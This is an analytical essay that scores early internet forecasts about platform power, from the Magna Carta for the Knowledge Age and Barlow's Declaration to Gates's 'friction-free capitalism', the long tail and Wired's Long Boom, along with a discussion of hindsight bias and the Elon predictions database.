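# How Early Internet Critics, Cyber-Libertarians and Industry Optimists Did at Forecasting Platform Power

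## The forecasters, their period and how to score them

Between about 1990 and 2010 the internet changed from a research network into a commercial system that people used for shopping, news, work and friendship. As it changed, engineers, activists, business writers and scholars published forecasts about who would gain power from it. Some expected networks to weaken governments and large firms, while others expected a handful of owners to end up with more control than telephone and broadcasting companies had ever held. Enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with events. Knowing which kinds of reasoning held up is useful because people now make very similar forecasts about artificial intelligence.

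Much of the dispute concerns platforms, which are services that connect groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and set the rules for how they deal with each other. Platform power is a platform owner's ability to set terms that users, workers, rivals or governments cannot easily refuse. For example, the owner of a phone's app store can take a larger cut of every sale and lose very few developers if they have no other way to reach the people who own that phone.

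Explanations of this power often use two ideas, network effects and lock-in. A network effect is the gain each user gets when more people use the same service. A telephone, for example, is more useful in a network of a million subscribers than in a network of ten because it can reach more people. On a marketplace the effect runs between groups, since more buyers attract more sellers, whose goods attract more buyers. Lock-in occurs when users would be worse off leaving a service than staying, even if a better one exists. For example, a seller with eight years of customer reviews on one site would have to start with none on another.

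A network effect does not by itself give anyone power. E-mail has a very strong one, but no single provider controls it because customers of one provider can write to customers of every other. Network effects also bind people less when they keep accounts on several services, which economists call multi-homing. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) later put these ideas into law. It defines a company as a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant impact on the market, runs an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched position. Regulators normally presume that a company meets these criteria if it is large enough, with thresholds that include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the Union. For companies below the thresholds, they can consider network effects, advantages from data, and lock-in.

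### From research network to platforms

In 1986 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NSFNET, a network that linked academic researchers to supercomputer centres. It grew from about 2,000 connected computers that year to more than 2 million by 1993, according to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*. Because NSF's rules limited commercial traffic, the few commercial networks set up their own exchange in 1991 to pass traffic directly between them, as the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* recounts. Tim Berners-Lee, an engineer at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, had meanwhile developed the World Wide Web, and in 1993 a free browser called Mosaic made it easy to use. NSF shut down the NSFNET backbone on April 30, 1995 (NSF, 1995), which left the American internet to private carriers. Amazon opened as an online bookstore that July. Netscape, a browser company that members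 of the Mosaic team helped found, first sold shares the same year at $28, and they opened at $70, according to Elon University's account of the period.

A stock market boom followed. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, peaked at 5,048.62 in March 2000 and fell to a low of 1,114.11 on October 9, 2002 (Associated Press, *Nasdaq reaches for dot-com peak*, 2013), a drop of 78%. Many people took the crash as proof that enthusiasts had oversold the web.

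The publisher Tim O'Reilly and colleagues drew the opposite lesson. They noticed that the surviving companies had things in common, named the pattern "Web 2.0", and held a conference under that name in October 2004. O'Reilly's *What Is Web 2.0* (2005) contrasts Netscape with Google. Netscape planned to use its desktop browser to sell server software, but browsers and servers both became commodities. Google sold no software and instead ran a service built on a huge database. O'Reilly argued that software became more valuable the more data it managed and the more that data changed.

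The platforms now most debated developed before and after that essay: Google in search from 1998, Facebook in social networking from 2004, Amazon as both a shop and a marketplace for other sellers, and Apple's App Store from 2008. In July 2020 the chief executives of all four companies testified before a subcommittee of the US House Judiciary Committee, at a hearing whose title referred to the companies' dominance.

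### Four groups of forecasters

Cyber-libertarians held that networks, if left unregulated, would free individuals from large organisations and governments. Industry optimists were business leaders, consultants and journalists who forecast that the commercial internet would spread opportunity widely. They shared much of the libertarians' optimism but were usually less hostile to the state and more interested in markets.

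Net critics argued that the internet would reproduce or deepen existing inequalities of ownership and power. Institutional analysts were scholars who forecast from specific mechanisms, such as network effects, software design, law and organisational habit. They often reached gloomy conclusions too, but critics typically started from who owned the wires and the media companies, while analysts typically started from how a particular piece of software or law would change what people did.

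The four labels are safer to apply to arguments than to people, because some people fit two groups. O'Reilly was a businessman with a conference to promote, and his 2005 essay is optimistic in tone, but its central argument about data is the kind an institutional analyst would make. Constance Book and Michael Frontani of Elon University had the same difficulty in *Forecasting the Internet*, for which they catalogued 244 predictions that the press had carried between 1993 and 1995. They tried to sort the forecasters into academics, industry experts, engineers and journalists, but gave up because too many people belonged in more than one category.

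### The scoring rule

To be scored, a forecast must first be precise enough to be wrong. Book and Frontani quote a forecast by *Time* magazine's board of economists that no event could have refuted: "The Internet will transform nearly everything, mostly for good."

Forecasts that meet this standard are scored on four criteria. Direction is whether the predicted outcome happened. Beneficiary is whether the party the forecaster named was the one that gained. Mechanism is whether the outcome happened for the stated reason, which matters because we can learn little about the next case from someone who was right by accident. Timing is whether the outcome happened when the forecaster expected.

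| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Hit | Direction, beneficiary and mechanism are right, and so is the timing if the forecaster gave a date |
| Partial hit | Direction is right, but at least one of the other checks fails |
| Miss | Direction is wrong |
| Unscorable | The wording is too vague to fail, or the forecast depended on a condition that never held |

An undated forecast can still be a hit, but a weaker one, because it has had decades to come true. All such verdicts are reasoned judgements. The beneficiary check is especially open to argument, because a forecaster who names "large corporations" as the winners will nearly always be right about at least one company.

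*Welcome to the Emerald City! Please Ignore the Man Behind the Curtain* (November 1994) illustrates the rule. John Monberg, then a graduate student in New York State, wrote the essay for an online magazine about computer communication. Monberg predicted that control over information would operate "not so much through government censorship but by commercial pressure". Telephone companies, cable companies and media firms were buying into each other, and the telephone company US West had put $2.5 billion into Time Warner. Monberg expected the resulting conglomerates to monopolize the single wire into each household and use that monopoly to charge high fees and shut out competitors and unwelcome content.

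Monberg's forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. Its direction was broadly right, since private companies did come to set the terms on which a great deal of information reaches people. But Monberg was mostly wrong about who would benefit. The European Union can name gatekeepers in services such as search engines, social networks, video sharing, operating systems and cloud computing, and the law expressly excludes the markets for communications networks. That exclusion alone is only modest evidence, because a separate EU directive covers networks. The four companies at the 2020 hearing are further evidence, as none of them rose by owning the wires into people's homes. Monberg was also wrong about the mechanism, because network effects, data and lock-in mattered more than a monopoly over cable. Monberg gave no date. The forecast is a partial hit, though a reader who cares most about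 the price of home broadband, where a household may have only one or two suppliers, could reasonably score it higher.

### Why scores given afterwards mislead

Anyone scoring Monberg today knows about Google and Facebook and cannot easily set that knowledge aside. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was before it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read only the passage. For each of the other four, a sentence added at the end presented a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of those groups received a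 false ending.

English-speaking students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% when students read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students judged an outcome more likely when they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to British officers having learned caution after early defeats.

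In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They barely managed it, as the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other people who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points. Anyone who judges a forecaster from 1994 has a task close to the one in the third experiment.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The report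 of the other failure has a very similar title and describes the result in almost the same words, so it may be an earlier account of the same study. The size of the bias in this task is therefore uncertain. Its existence is better supported, because Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes how other researchers have found it in a wide range of settings. Fischhoff adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it. For old internet forecasts, that means reading each forecast's exact words alongside what rivals were predicting in the same years.

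People also tend to listen to the forecasters whose successes they remember. Suppose one start-up in a hundred becomes a giant. A commentator who predicts that every start-up will become a giant will be right about every winner and wrong about the other 99 in each hundred. A commentator who gives each start-up a 1% chance is a far better forecaster but will never have picked a winner. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang worked this out formally in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) and found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that, over three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, the well-known experts with a big win against the consensus had the worst overall records.

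Famous failures are also remembered selectively. Clifford Stoll is still notorious for arguing in 1995 that shopping needed personal contact and that the internet could not replace it, but Quartz points out that some of his underlying worries, about fraud and trust, were sound. The New Statesman (2016) sent its readers to a collection of old predictions for fun, and quoted Berners-Lee's hope that his daughter would one day find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet.

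Vague wording is a bigger problem for scoring than either kind of fame. Book and Frontani did not try to grade their 244 predictions because the wording made most of them impossible to measure, and few forecasters gave a time frame more specific than phrases like "in the years ahead". Among the exceptions, Vinton Cerf, who helped to design the internet, predicted in 1994 that it would have 300 million users by the end of the decade, which was close. Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology guessed a billion by 2000, more than twice the real number. Negroponte drew a good deal of criticism for it, but a specific number is more useful for scoring than a vague phrase, even when the number is wrong.

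Some forecasts were warnings, and a warning may not come true because people acted on it. In 1992 the House Judiciary Committee warned that the regional telephone companies created by the break-up of AT&T had "bottleneck" control of local lines, and could use it against the thousands of firms that depended on those lines. The committee approved bills to restrain them, and parts of those bills became law, in modified form, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Monberg, who feared the single wire, also called for public action in those years. Nobody can say how much the Act affected the outcome. It seems fair to excuse a failed warning only if a specific intervention targeted the mechanism the forecaster described, because otherwise any forecaster whose warning failed could claim to have prevented the harm.

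### The Elon database

A collection of predictions chosen without regard to who turned out to be right can partly correct for selective memory. The closest example for this period is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people, all from 1990 to 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and funding from the university and Pew Research.

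The team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" and then eight months searching for those names in books, newspaper and periodical databases, and search engines. They kept any prediction they found from the right years, including those by people not on the list, and ended up with material from nearly 500 publications. They did not mark predictions as accurate or inaccurate, because Elon University considered it too early to tell. The team filed each statement under one of eight topics, most of which have subtopics. Several of these, including "Jurisdiction/Control", "Privacy/Surveillance" and "Employment", closely match the disputes over platform power. The team also sorted the speakers by background, into groups such as entrepreneurs, futurists, politicians and research scientists. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* describes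 this sorting as subjective, with one coder deciding and one other person checking.

The database is useful for checking whether an idea was circulating at the time, and in what words. If a forecast now looks uniquely far-sighted, a search may turn up a dozen others who predicted the same thing or, just as confidently, the opposite.

Elon University's collection cannot show what share of people held a view. The search began with names prominent enough to find in 2003, after the crash, so some hindsight affected the selection from the start. Gates and Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions, and many quotations passed through a reporter or an editor first. Individual entries need checking against the originals. The entry for Monberg is dated January 1, 1994, ten months before the essay came out, and is filed under "Role of Govt./Industry", so a search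 of "Jurisdiction/Control" would miss it. Another entry comes from a National Research Council committee, which wrote that government "should permit no one to exercise monopoly control" over what the network carried. Scoring that as a forecast would be a mistake because it is a recommendation.

The collection also stops in 1995, before Google or Facebook existed. The nearest equivalents for later years are the surveys of experts that Elon and Pew ran from 2004 on. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) caution in *Predicting the Internet* that the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample.

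## The cyber-libertarian forecast: networks would disperse power

Cyber-libertarians reasoned that governments, broadcasters and large companies were powerful because they controlled scarce resources, such as television channels, computing power or expert knowledge, and could therefore set terms for everyone else. They expected cheap computers and networks to end this scarcity, so that people who disliked one organisation's terms could go elsewhere.

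*Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) set out the economic part of this case. People usually call the essay the Magna Carta, after its subtitle, "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". Its four named authors were Esther Dyson, who edited a technology newsletter; George Gilder, a writer on economics and technology; George Keyworth, formerly President Reagan's science adviser; and the futurist Alvin Toffler. According to Reason's *On the Frontier*, Dyson advised the Clinton administration directly and Newt Gingrich's Republicans indirectly, through the Progress & Freedom Foundation, the Washington organisation that released the essay.

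The authors credited "many dozens of people" and wrote that nobody had given the text final approval, so attributing a particular sentence to any one author is risky. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database at Elon University nevertheless files the essay's prediction about bureaucracy under Dyson alone.

### How cheap knowledge would disperse power

Dyson and colleagues began with production costs, writing that "inexpensive knowledge destroys economies-of-scale". A producer has an economy of scale when its cost per item falls as output rises, which is why one large car plant can undersell ten small ones. They argued that computers were pushing the extra cost of variety towards zero, so a small firm could make goods to order and still compete with factories that had kept prices low by making long runs of identical goods.

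They then turned to natural monopolies, markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The usual example was a local telephone system with a copper wire into every house. Dyson and colleagues argued that a newcomer could now use radio or a television cable instead of laying a second copper wire. They called this "dynamic competition", which they wrote produces the car where ordinary competition might produce faster horses. By this argument, even a dominant firm would not be safe for long if a new technology could make its whole investment obsolete.

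The authors drew a political conclusion from the economics. They argued that officials and managers had made decisions for everyone else because knowledge and communications capacity were scarce. Once both were plentiful, and society had become too complex to plan centrally, bureaucracy would die. Government would become "vastly smaller (perhaps by 50 percent or more)", which they called an inevitable implication of the change.

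The claim about economies of scale is the weakest part of this chain. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the cost per customer keeps falling as the seller grows. The information scholar Philip Agre pressed this objection. Dyson and colleagues had a partial answer, because they expected the most valuable knowledge to be perishable and made to order, like a consultant's advice. A seller cannot spread the cost of that kind of knowledge over millions of copies.

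### Why it looked reasonable in 1994

Recent events supported the forecast. Fax machines and overnight couriers had taken business from the US Postal Service, which still had a legal monopoly on mail. In twenty years, American television had expanded from a few broadcast stations to broadcast, cable and satellite. Wireless and cable companies were starting to compete with local telephone companies. IBM, the main example, had held more than half of the world computer market in 1980, then lost ground to dozens of start-ups when the personal computer arrived.

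Forecasters had also underestimated computer sales. In Educom Review's *Talking with George Gilder* (1994), Gilder recalled that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Andy Grove of Intel had expected the industry to sell 34 to 37 million personal computers in 1993. It sold almost 50 million. People who had seen this happen had good reason to distrust anyone who thought the old order was secure.

These examples are strong evidence that a new technology can break an old monopoly, but much weaker evidence that it will prevent another from forming, because they mostly describe the years when newcomers were still challenging established companies. By 1994 most personal computers ran Microsoft's operating system, yet the essay does not mention Microsoft.

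### Gilder on life after television

In *Life After Television*, a revised edition of his 1990 book, Gilder (1994) applied similar reasoning to the media. A television set can only show what stations send, and because there are few channels, each station has to appeal to tastes that most viewers share. A personal computer can search, store and transmit, so with a fast enough connection, viewers could each watch their first choice and every household could broadcast.

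Gilder put dates on this forecast. In a passage from the book quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Gilder predicted that the industries built around telephones and televisions "will not survive the century". In a 1994 magazine article quoted in the same database, Gilder predicted that networks of equal computers with "no center at all" would replace the mass media within ten years.

The interviewer from Educom Review pointed out that trials of interactive television in Cerritos and Denver had won little loyalty from subscribers. Gilder blamed the trials' use of television sets instead of computers. The interviewer also asked whether the 55,000 books published each year in the United States had improved the culture, or whether a few heavily promoted bestsellers had mattered more. Gilder replied that America produced a great deal of art and literature that the elite media missed. That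 may well be true, but it does not settle the question, because most people could still watch the same few channels on a network that offers millions.

### Why governments would lose their grip

In February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which included penalties for indecent speech online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, replied the same day from Davos with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and no means of enforcement that anyone there had reason to fear. States coerce people physically, and Barlow argued that online identities have no bodies. He wrote that China, Russia, Singapore, the United States and three other countries were building guard posts on the frontiers of cyberspace, and forecast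 that these would hold for only "a small time".

In *Law And Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post made a more careful legal argument for this conclusion. They started from the fact that a message costs about the same and arrives about as fast wherever it comes from. An internet address need not match a place, and users often cannot tell which country they are dealing with. Officials could not inspect so much traffic, and a determined user could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

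Johnson and Post also objected in principle to governments regulating any site their residents could open. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page on those grounds. By that reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate any American site, and every site would have to obey every country's laws at once. Johnson and Post proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place and generally defer to the rules its users and system operators made for themselves.

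Johnson and Post qualified the forecast in two ways. They wrote that territorial control was "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that wanted to take part in global commerce, so a country willing to accept the economic loss might still manage it. They also argued that system operators would not become new rulers, because users could leave any online space they disliked and take their intangible property with them. But they accepted that where leaving is "impossible, costly, or painful", people need a say in how others govern them. Their argument about operators therefore fails where users are strongly locked in.

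### May on encryption and taxes

Timothy May, a co-founder of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of privacy activists, shared Barlow's expectation that governments would lose power, but based it on cryptography rather than geography. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, written in 1988, he forecast that anonymous communication would "alter completely" the nature of regulation and the ability to tax. He expected computers to become fast enough within ten years to make the tools affordable and "essentially unstoppable".

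In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May (1994) explained how the tools would work together. With public-key encryption, anyone can use a person's published key to lock a message, but only that person's private key will open it, so strangers can write to each other in secret without meeting first. A remailer is a computer that forwards a message without showing the recipient who sent it. A sender can chain several remailers, with a layer of encryption for each. Digital cash would let people pay each other without a trace. May argued that a ban on encrypted messages would fail as long as people could own private computers, and that to enforce one, a state would have to open up nearly every computer and connection, at home and abroad.

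May was more cautious in 1994 than in 1988. He made "no bold predictions" of change any time soon, and did not expect a wholesale move to life in cyberspace for at least a few decades. He called digital money "probably the weakest link", since it was hard to use and an obvious target for banking and tax law. About 20 Cypherpunk remailers were running, and he expected hundreds within a few years. He also expected a new elite, because people comfortable with the tools could avoid taxes others still had to pay.

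### Forecasts, wishes and demands

All these writers mixed predictions with other kinds of statement. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, pointed out that sceptics about internet regulation made both descriptive claims about what governments could do and normative claims about what they should do. Barlow's denial that governments had a moral right to rule cyberspace was a normative claim, and his hope for a civilisation "more humane and fair" was a wish. Johnson and Post recommended that courts defer to online rules, and Dyson and colleagues called for antitrust law to replace price regulation.

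Eight claims are specific enough to score. L stands for libertarian, and the last column gives an interpretation of what would refute each claim.

| No. | Forecast | Forecaster | Deadline | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Technology keeps turning monopolies in computing and communications into competitive markets | Dyson and colleagues | None | A few firms hold lasting control of major online markets |
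| L2 | Bureaucratic organisations decline, and government shrinks by perhaps half | Dyson and colleagues | None | Governments and large firms stay as big relative to the economy |
| L3 | The personal computer displaces the television and telephone, and their industries collapse | Gilder | 2000 for the industries, 2004 for the devices | Both industries survive |
| L4 | Networks of equals with no centre replace the mass media | Gilder | 2004 | Most online communication runs through a few companies |
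| L5 | National barriers to online information fail, including China's | Barlow | "A small time" | A large trading country filters the net effectively for decades |
| L6 | Governments cannot enforce territorial law online, and users' own rules replace it | Johnson and Post | None | Online services routinely obey national laws |
| L7 | Users can leave online spaces easily, so operators gain no state-like power | Johnson and Post | None | Leaving major services is costly for most users |
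| L8 | Encryption and digital cash sharply reduce states' power to tax and watch people | May | 1998 for the tools, none for the effects | States tax and watch people as effectively as before |

L7 was more a premise of Johnson and Post's argument than a prediction, but it is worth scoring because they needed it to dismiss the danger of private rule. L8 combines two outcomes, and one could occur without the other.

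Dyson and colleagues left themselves a possible but weak excuse for L1 and L2. They wrote that the new age would not deliver on its potential unless its supporters also won politically and repealed the old laws. A defender could argue that this never fully happened, so neither forecast can be scored. But Dyson and colleagues also called smaller government inevitable and wrote that the new age "will arrive" whoever won the political fight.

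### Moore's objection: who would benefit

On January 20, 1995, Richard K. Moore circulated a hostile commentary on the Magna Carta from Wexford, Ireland. In the first half, *Magna Carta Analyzed (1/2)*, Moore (1995) complained that the Magna Carta kept changing what it meant by an individual. For example, it objected to government demanding "massive payments from citizens" for the use of broadcast frequencies. Moore replied that he had never paid the government large sums to watch television, and that communications companies paid the licence fees. He also noted that the Magna Carta called governments the last great stronghold of bureaucracy and overlooked corporations.

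The more serious charge concerned cable and telephone companies. Dyson and colleagues had cited competition between them as evidence that monopolies were dissolving. Later in the same essay, they urged regulators to permit "much greater collaboration" between the two industries, so that the telephone companies' fibre could join up with 57 million cable connections, and called obstructing this "socially elitist". They also wanted to end price regulation. Moore (1995), in *Magna Carta Analyzed (2/2)*, concluded that together these changes would create an "unregulated monopoly" over the network. *Cyberspace Inc & Robber Baron Age* (1995) carried an extract from his longer article, which warned of a corporate monopoly "priced at whatever the traffic will bear". Moore thus expected power to end up in the same hands as Monberg had.

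The authors could have answered that collaboration is not a merger, and that they wanted antitrust law to police the industry. Their better reply was in a passage on capacity that Moore left out of his condensed version. When capacity is scarce, they wrote, whoever owns the wire must decide what it carries, and it "really doesn't matter who the owner is". They argued that joining the two networks would create so much capacity that nobody would need to ration it.

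This reply meets part of the objection, because abundant capacity removes one reason for an owner to choose between programmes. But it does not stop a sole owner from charging high prices. The antitrust answer is weaker still, because Dyson and colleagues admitted that "no sensible framework exists today" for the antitrust issues. Moore had found a gap between the essay's forecast of dispersed power and the policies it advocated.

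Another defence was that governments were the greater danger. Ed Carp argued on the Cypherpunks list that month that governments always undermine people's right to choose for themselves. A subscriber signing as Rick (1995) answered in *Re: PFF's Magna Carta and the new netserfs* that companies with unrestrained economic power do the same. Johnson and Post would have replied that people can leave a company more easily than a country, which again makes L7 crucial.

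### What the authors said later

Knowledge at Wharton reports that Dyson, in a later talk at the business school, admitted she was embarrassed by several predictions in her 1997 book *Release 2.0* and worried about the treatment of personal data online. Those admissions concern the book, so they are only indirect evidence of how she came to see the Magna Carta.

Barlow mostly stood by the Declaration. In 2004 he remarked of its optimism that "we all get older and smarter", according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015). But in UOC's *The internet allows for liberation like no other technology before it* (2011), an interview with a Catalan university, he said that much of the Declaration applied more than ever. On its twentieth anniversary he told *The Economist* that he stood by much of the text. He expected critics to bring up China, and argued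 that the Chinese knew they could not compete globally unless their best minds had full contact with the best minds elsewhere, as Afflictor's *I Will Stand By Much Of The Document As Written* records. This argument is close to Johnson and Post's qualification about global commerce, and narrower than his 1996 claim.

After Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance, Barlow also wrote that he had always expected such a system and had predicted utopia hoping to help bring it about. If so, the Declaration was partly a call to action presented as a forecast. Hindsight may also have influenced his account, since the Declaration does not warn about companies that watch their users.

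## The optimists' forecast: open markets and shared production

Industry optimists agreed with the cyber-libertarians that networks would weaken organisations that depended on scarcity, but they wrote more about shops, banks and employers than about states. They started from what economists call transaction costs, the time and money a buyer spends finding sellers, comparing their prices and deciding which one to trust to deliver. Travel agents, wholesalers and stockbrokers earned a living by handling these tasks for other people. If a network could do the same work for almost nothing, buyers and sellers could deal directly and keep the commission.

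### Gates and the universal middleman

Bill Gates, then chief executive of Microsoft, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Road Ahead* (1995), in a chapter called "Friction-Free Capitalism". In passages that Elon University later collected, Gates described how a buyer could tell a computer to find a product at the best price, or to haggle with several sellers' computers. Servers around the world would take the bids, handle security and transfer the money. He also expected online banks with no branches, whose fees would reflect "broad, efficient competition".

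Journalists soon reduced the chapter to disintermediation, the removal of middlemen between producers and customers. In January 1996 a Los Angeles Times columnist, in *‘Friction-Free’ Economy Rhetoric Holds a Time Bomb*, pictured a shopper in 2025 buying a refrigerator directly from a factory in northwest China. The columnist believed the forecast but feared its effects, because most Americans who had lost factory jobs had found work in services, usually for lower pay, and no other sector was ready to take them if networks eliminated service jobs too.

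Gates's own forecast was more careful. In other extracts that Elon University holds, he wrote that middlemen would have to "contribute real value" to justify a commission, and that those who did would thrive. He expected it to take many years for their numbers to fall significantly. He also called the network itself "the ultimate go-between, the universal middleman". He described what its servers would do but not who would own them, which is a serious omission because the owner could charge everyone who had to trade through the network. Gates anticipated the functions of a platform quite well, but he expected consumers to receive the benefits.

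### Why middlemen might multiply

*The Economist* published a counter-forecast that March, in *Facts and friction* (1996). It drew on Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley who later became Google's chief economist. Varian agreed that travel agents would lose the advantage of knowing how to use special booking systems, but he argued that anyone could then become an agent without learning them. There might therefore be more agents than before, competing to design better holidays or collect better information about resorts. The magazine added that if the internet made the economy more productive, wages would rise, people's time would be worth more, and they would pay others to do more for them.

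Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a similar case in *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998). In the chapter *Making a Different Kind of Big*, he called the expectation of disintermediation "exactly wrong". When *Wired* began developing one of the first commercial websites in 1993, potential contributors talked about "unlimited shelf space" and "bypassing the editor", but the staff concluded from early prototypes that readers still needed intermediaries. Kelly reasoned that very cheap transactions leave room for several small commissions instead of one large one, and that people who can hear from everybody need help deciding whom to listen to. In a future where everyone had e-mail, he wanted as many intermediaries as possible between his mailbox and the other six billion users.

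Neither argument shows that these middlemen would be weak. Low barriers to entry make it easy to open a travel site, but not to attract as many customers as the site everyone already uses. Two or three middlemen can therefore get most of the business even in a market with thousands of them.

### The long tail

In a 2004 article and a 2006 book, both called *The Long Tail*, Chris Anderson, a later editor of *Wired*, forecast what people would buy when shelf space was unlimited. A record shop pays rent on every shelf, so it stocks only albums that enough people nearby will buy. An online shop can keep slow sellers in a cheap warehouse, or as files that cost almost nothing to store, and offer them to the whole country.

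On a chart of albums ranked by sales, a few hits form a tall head on the left, and many obscure albums form a long tail to the right. Anderson argued that the tail's combined sales could rival those of the head. He expected demand to shift from hits to niches as cheap recording and publishing tools lengthened the tail, online distribution made it available, and search engines and recommendations helped customers find what was in it.

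The recommendation step is the least certain, since software that suggests what other customers bought may send people back to the hits. Anderson could also be right about demand without producers gaining much. If an online bookshop sells ten copies each of 100,000 obscure titles, it profits from the whole tail of a million sales, while each title's author has sold only ten books.

### Companies of one

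Optimists applied the same reasoning to employment. In *The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy* (1998), a *Harvard Business Review* article, Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that large companies exist because managers have often found it cheaper to instruct an employee than to find an outsider and agree terms. E-mail and shared networks were making outsiders cheaper to find and coordinate. Malone and Laubacher therefore expected companies to hand more work to freelancers connected online, or "e-lancers", who would form a team for one project and then disband. Film crews already worked this way, and volunteers around the world had built the Linux operating system.

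The pair thought other futures were possible. In a 1997 working paper, they had contrasted shifting networks of small firms with the opposite scenario, "virtual countries", enormous companies that would look after most of their workers' needs.

Daniel Pink was more confident in *Free Agent Nation* (2001), a book about Americans who had left permanent jobs to work for themselves. The economist Arnold Kling, in *we may be giving up autonomy too readily*, recalls Pink's claim that the internet had fulfilled Karl Marx's vision of workers owning the means of production. The idea was that a knowledge worker's main tool was now a computer with an internet connection, which ordinary people could afford. But a freelance designer who owns a computer still has to find clients. If most clients hire through one website, its owner controls access to them, which the designer needs as much as the computer.

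Kelly had already considered this forecast and declined to make it. He added together the self-employed, independent contractors and temporary workers, and counted 25 million Americans "working as a unit of one". The total is probably too high, because many independent contractors are also self-employed. He noted that if the trend continued for a couple more decades, everyone would be a free agent. But he argued that networks also help very large organisations, and that it was just as likely that companies would grow far larger than General Motors had ever been.

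### The Long Boom and its ten spoilers

*Wired*'s cover story for July 1997, "The Long Boom", had the widest scope of these forecasts. Peter Schwartz, a futurist, and Peter Leyden, the magazine's features editor, wrote it as a history of 1980 to 2020. They expected governments everywhere to deregulate, privatise and open their economies to foreign investment, and new technology to spread through the resulting trade. A book version followed in 1999. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom* quotes the book's forecast of sustainable growth "between 4% and 6%" with rising wages and no inflation. The American economy has grown by a little over 2% a year on average since 2000.

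Schwartz and Leyden expected the gains to be shared because, as they wrote, "The more people in the network, the better for everyone." This network effect can benefit everyone while benefiting the network's owner far more than any member.

A sidebar listed ten things that could cut the boom short:

- a new cold war between China and the United States
- technologies that failed to raise productivity
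- a Russia run by criminals or by aggressive nationalists
- a halt to European integration
- an ecological crisis that disrupted food supplies
- a rise in crime and terrorism
- pollution that caused a surge in cancer
- soaring energy prices
- an uncontrollable plague
- a social and cultural backlash

The list became famous on Twitter in 2021, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that it was genuine. Readers who admired its foresight judged it generously. The European Union had 15 members in 1997 and now has 27, most of which share a currency, and the imagined plague killed 200 million people, many times the toll of Covid-19. More important for the history of platform power, Schwartz and Leyden did not list the possibility that a few companies would take most of the gains.

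Leyden later assessed the forecast himself and concluded that the main story had "pretty much played out by 2020", as quoted in Dave Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom*. He cited the growth in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion, the rise in the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 to 30,000, and Apple's recovery from near-bankruptcy to become the first trillion-dollar company. He accepted that all ten dangers had appeared in some form but thought they had not stopped the boom.

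Karpf, a scholar of political communication, read *Wired*'s whole back catalogue in the summer of 2018, according to *What I'm looking for in the WIRED back catalog*. He argues that people who adjust old predictions until they seem correct learn nothing from them. In his view, Schwartz and Leyden began with optimism and then looked for trends to support it. They did better on technology than on social behaviour, where they forecast a return of generosity towards the poor and a welcome for skilled immigrants. Karpf adds that their optimism distracted from tax policy while "a handful of monopolists" took the gains. In *The end of the Long Boom*, Will Dunn (2022) called the central idea a "smug neoliberal fantasy".

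Karpf's complaint about the scoring is persuasive. Leyden can fairly count the 800 million people who escaped extreme poverty in China as a forecasting success, since he and Schwartz had predicted that poorer economies would benefit most. But Apple's value and the Dow mainly show that shareholders did well, a much narrower result than they forecast.

A former *Wired* editor objected that another of Karpf's essays overstated the early magazine's optimism. Kelly's book gives this objection some support, because he expected networks to produce monopolies.

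### Insiders who expected concentration

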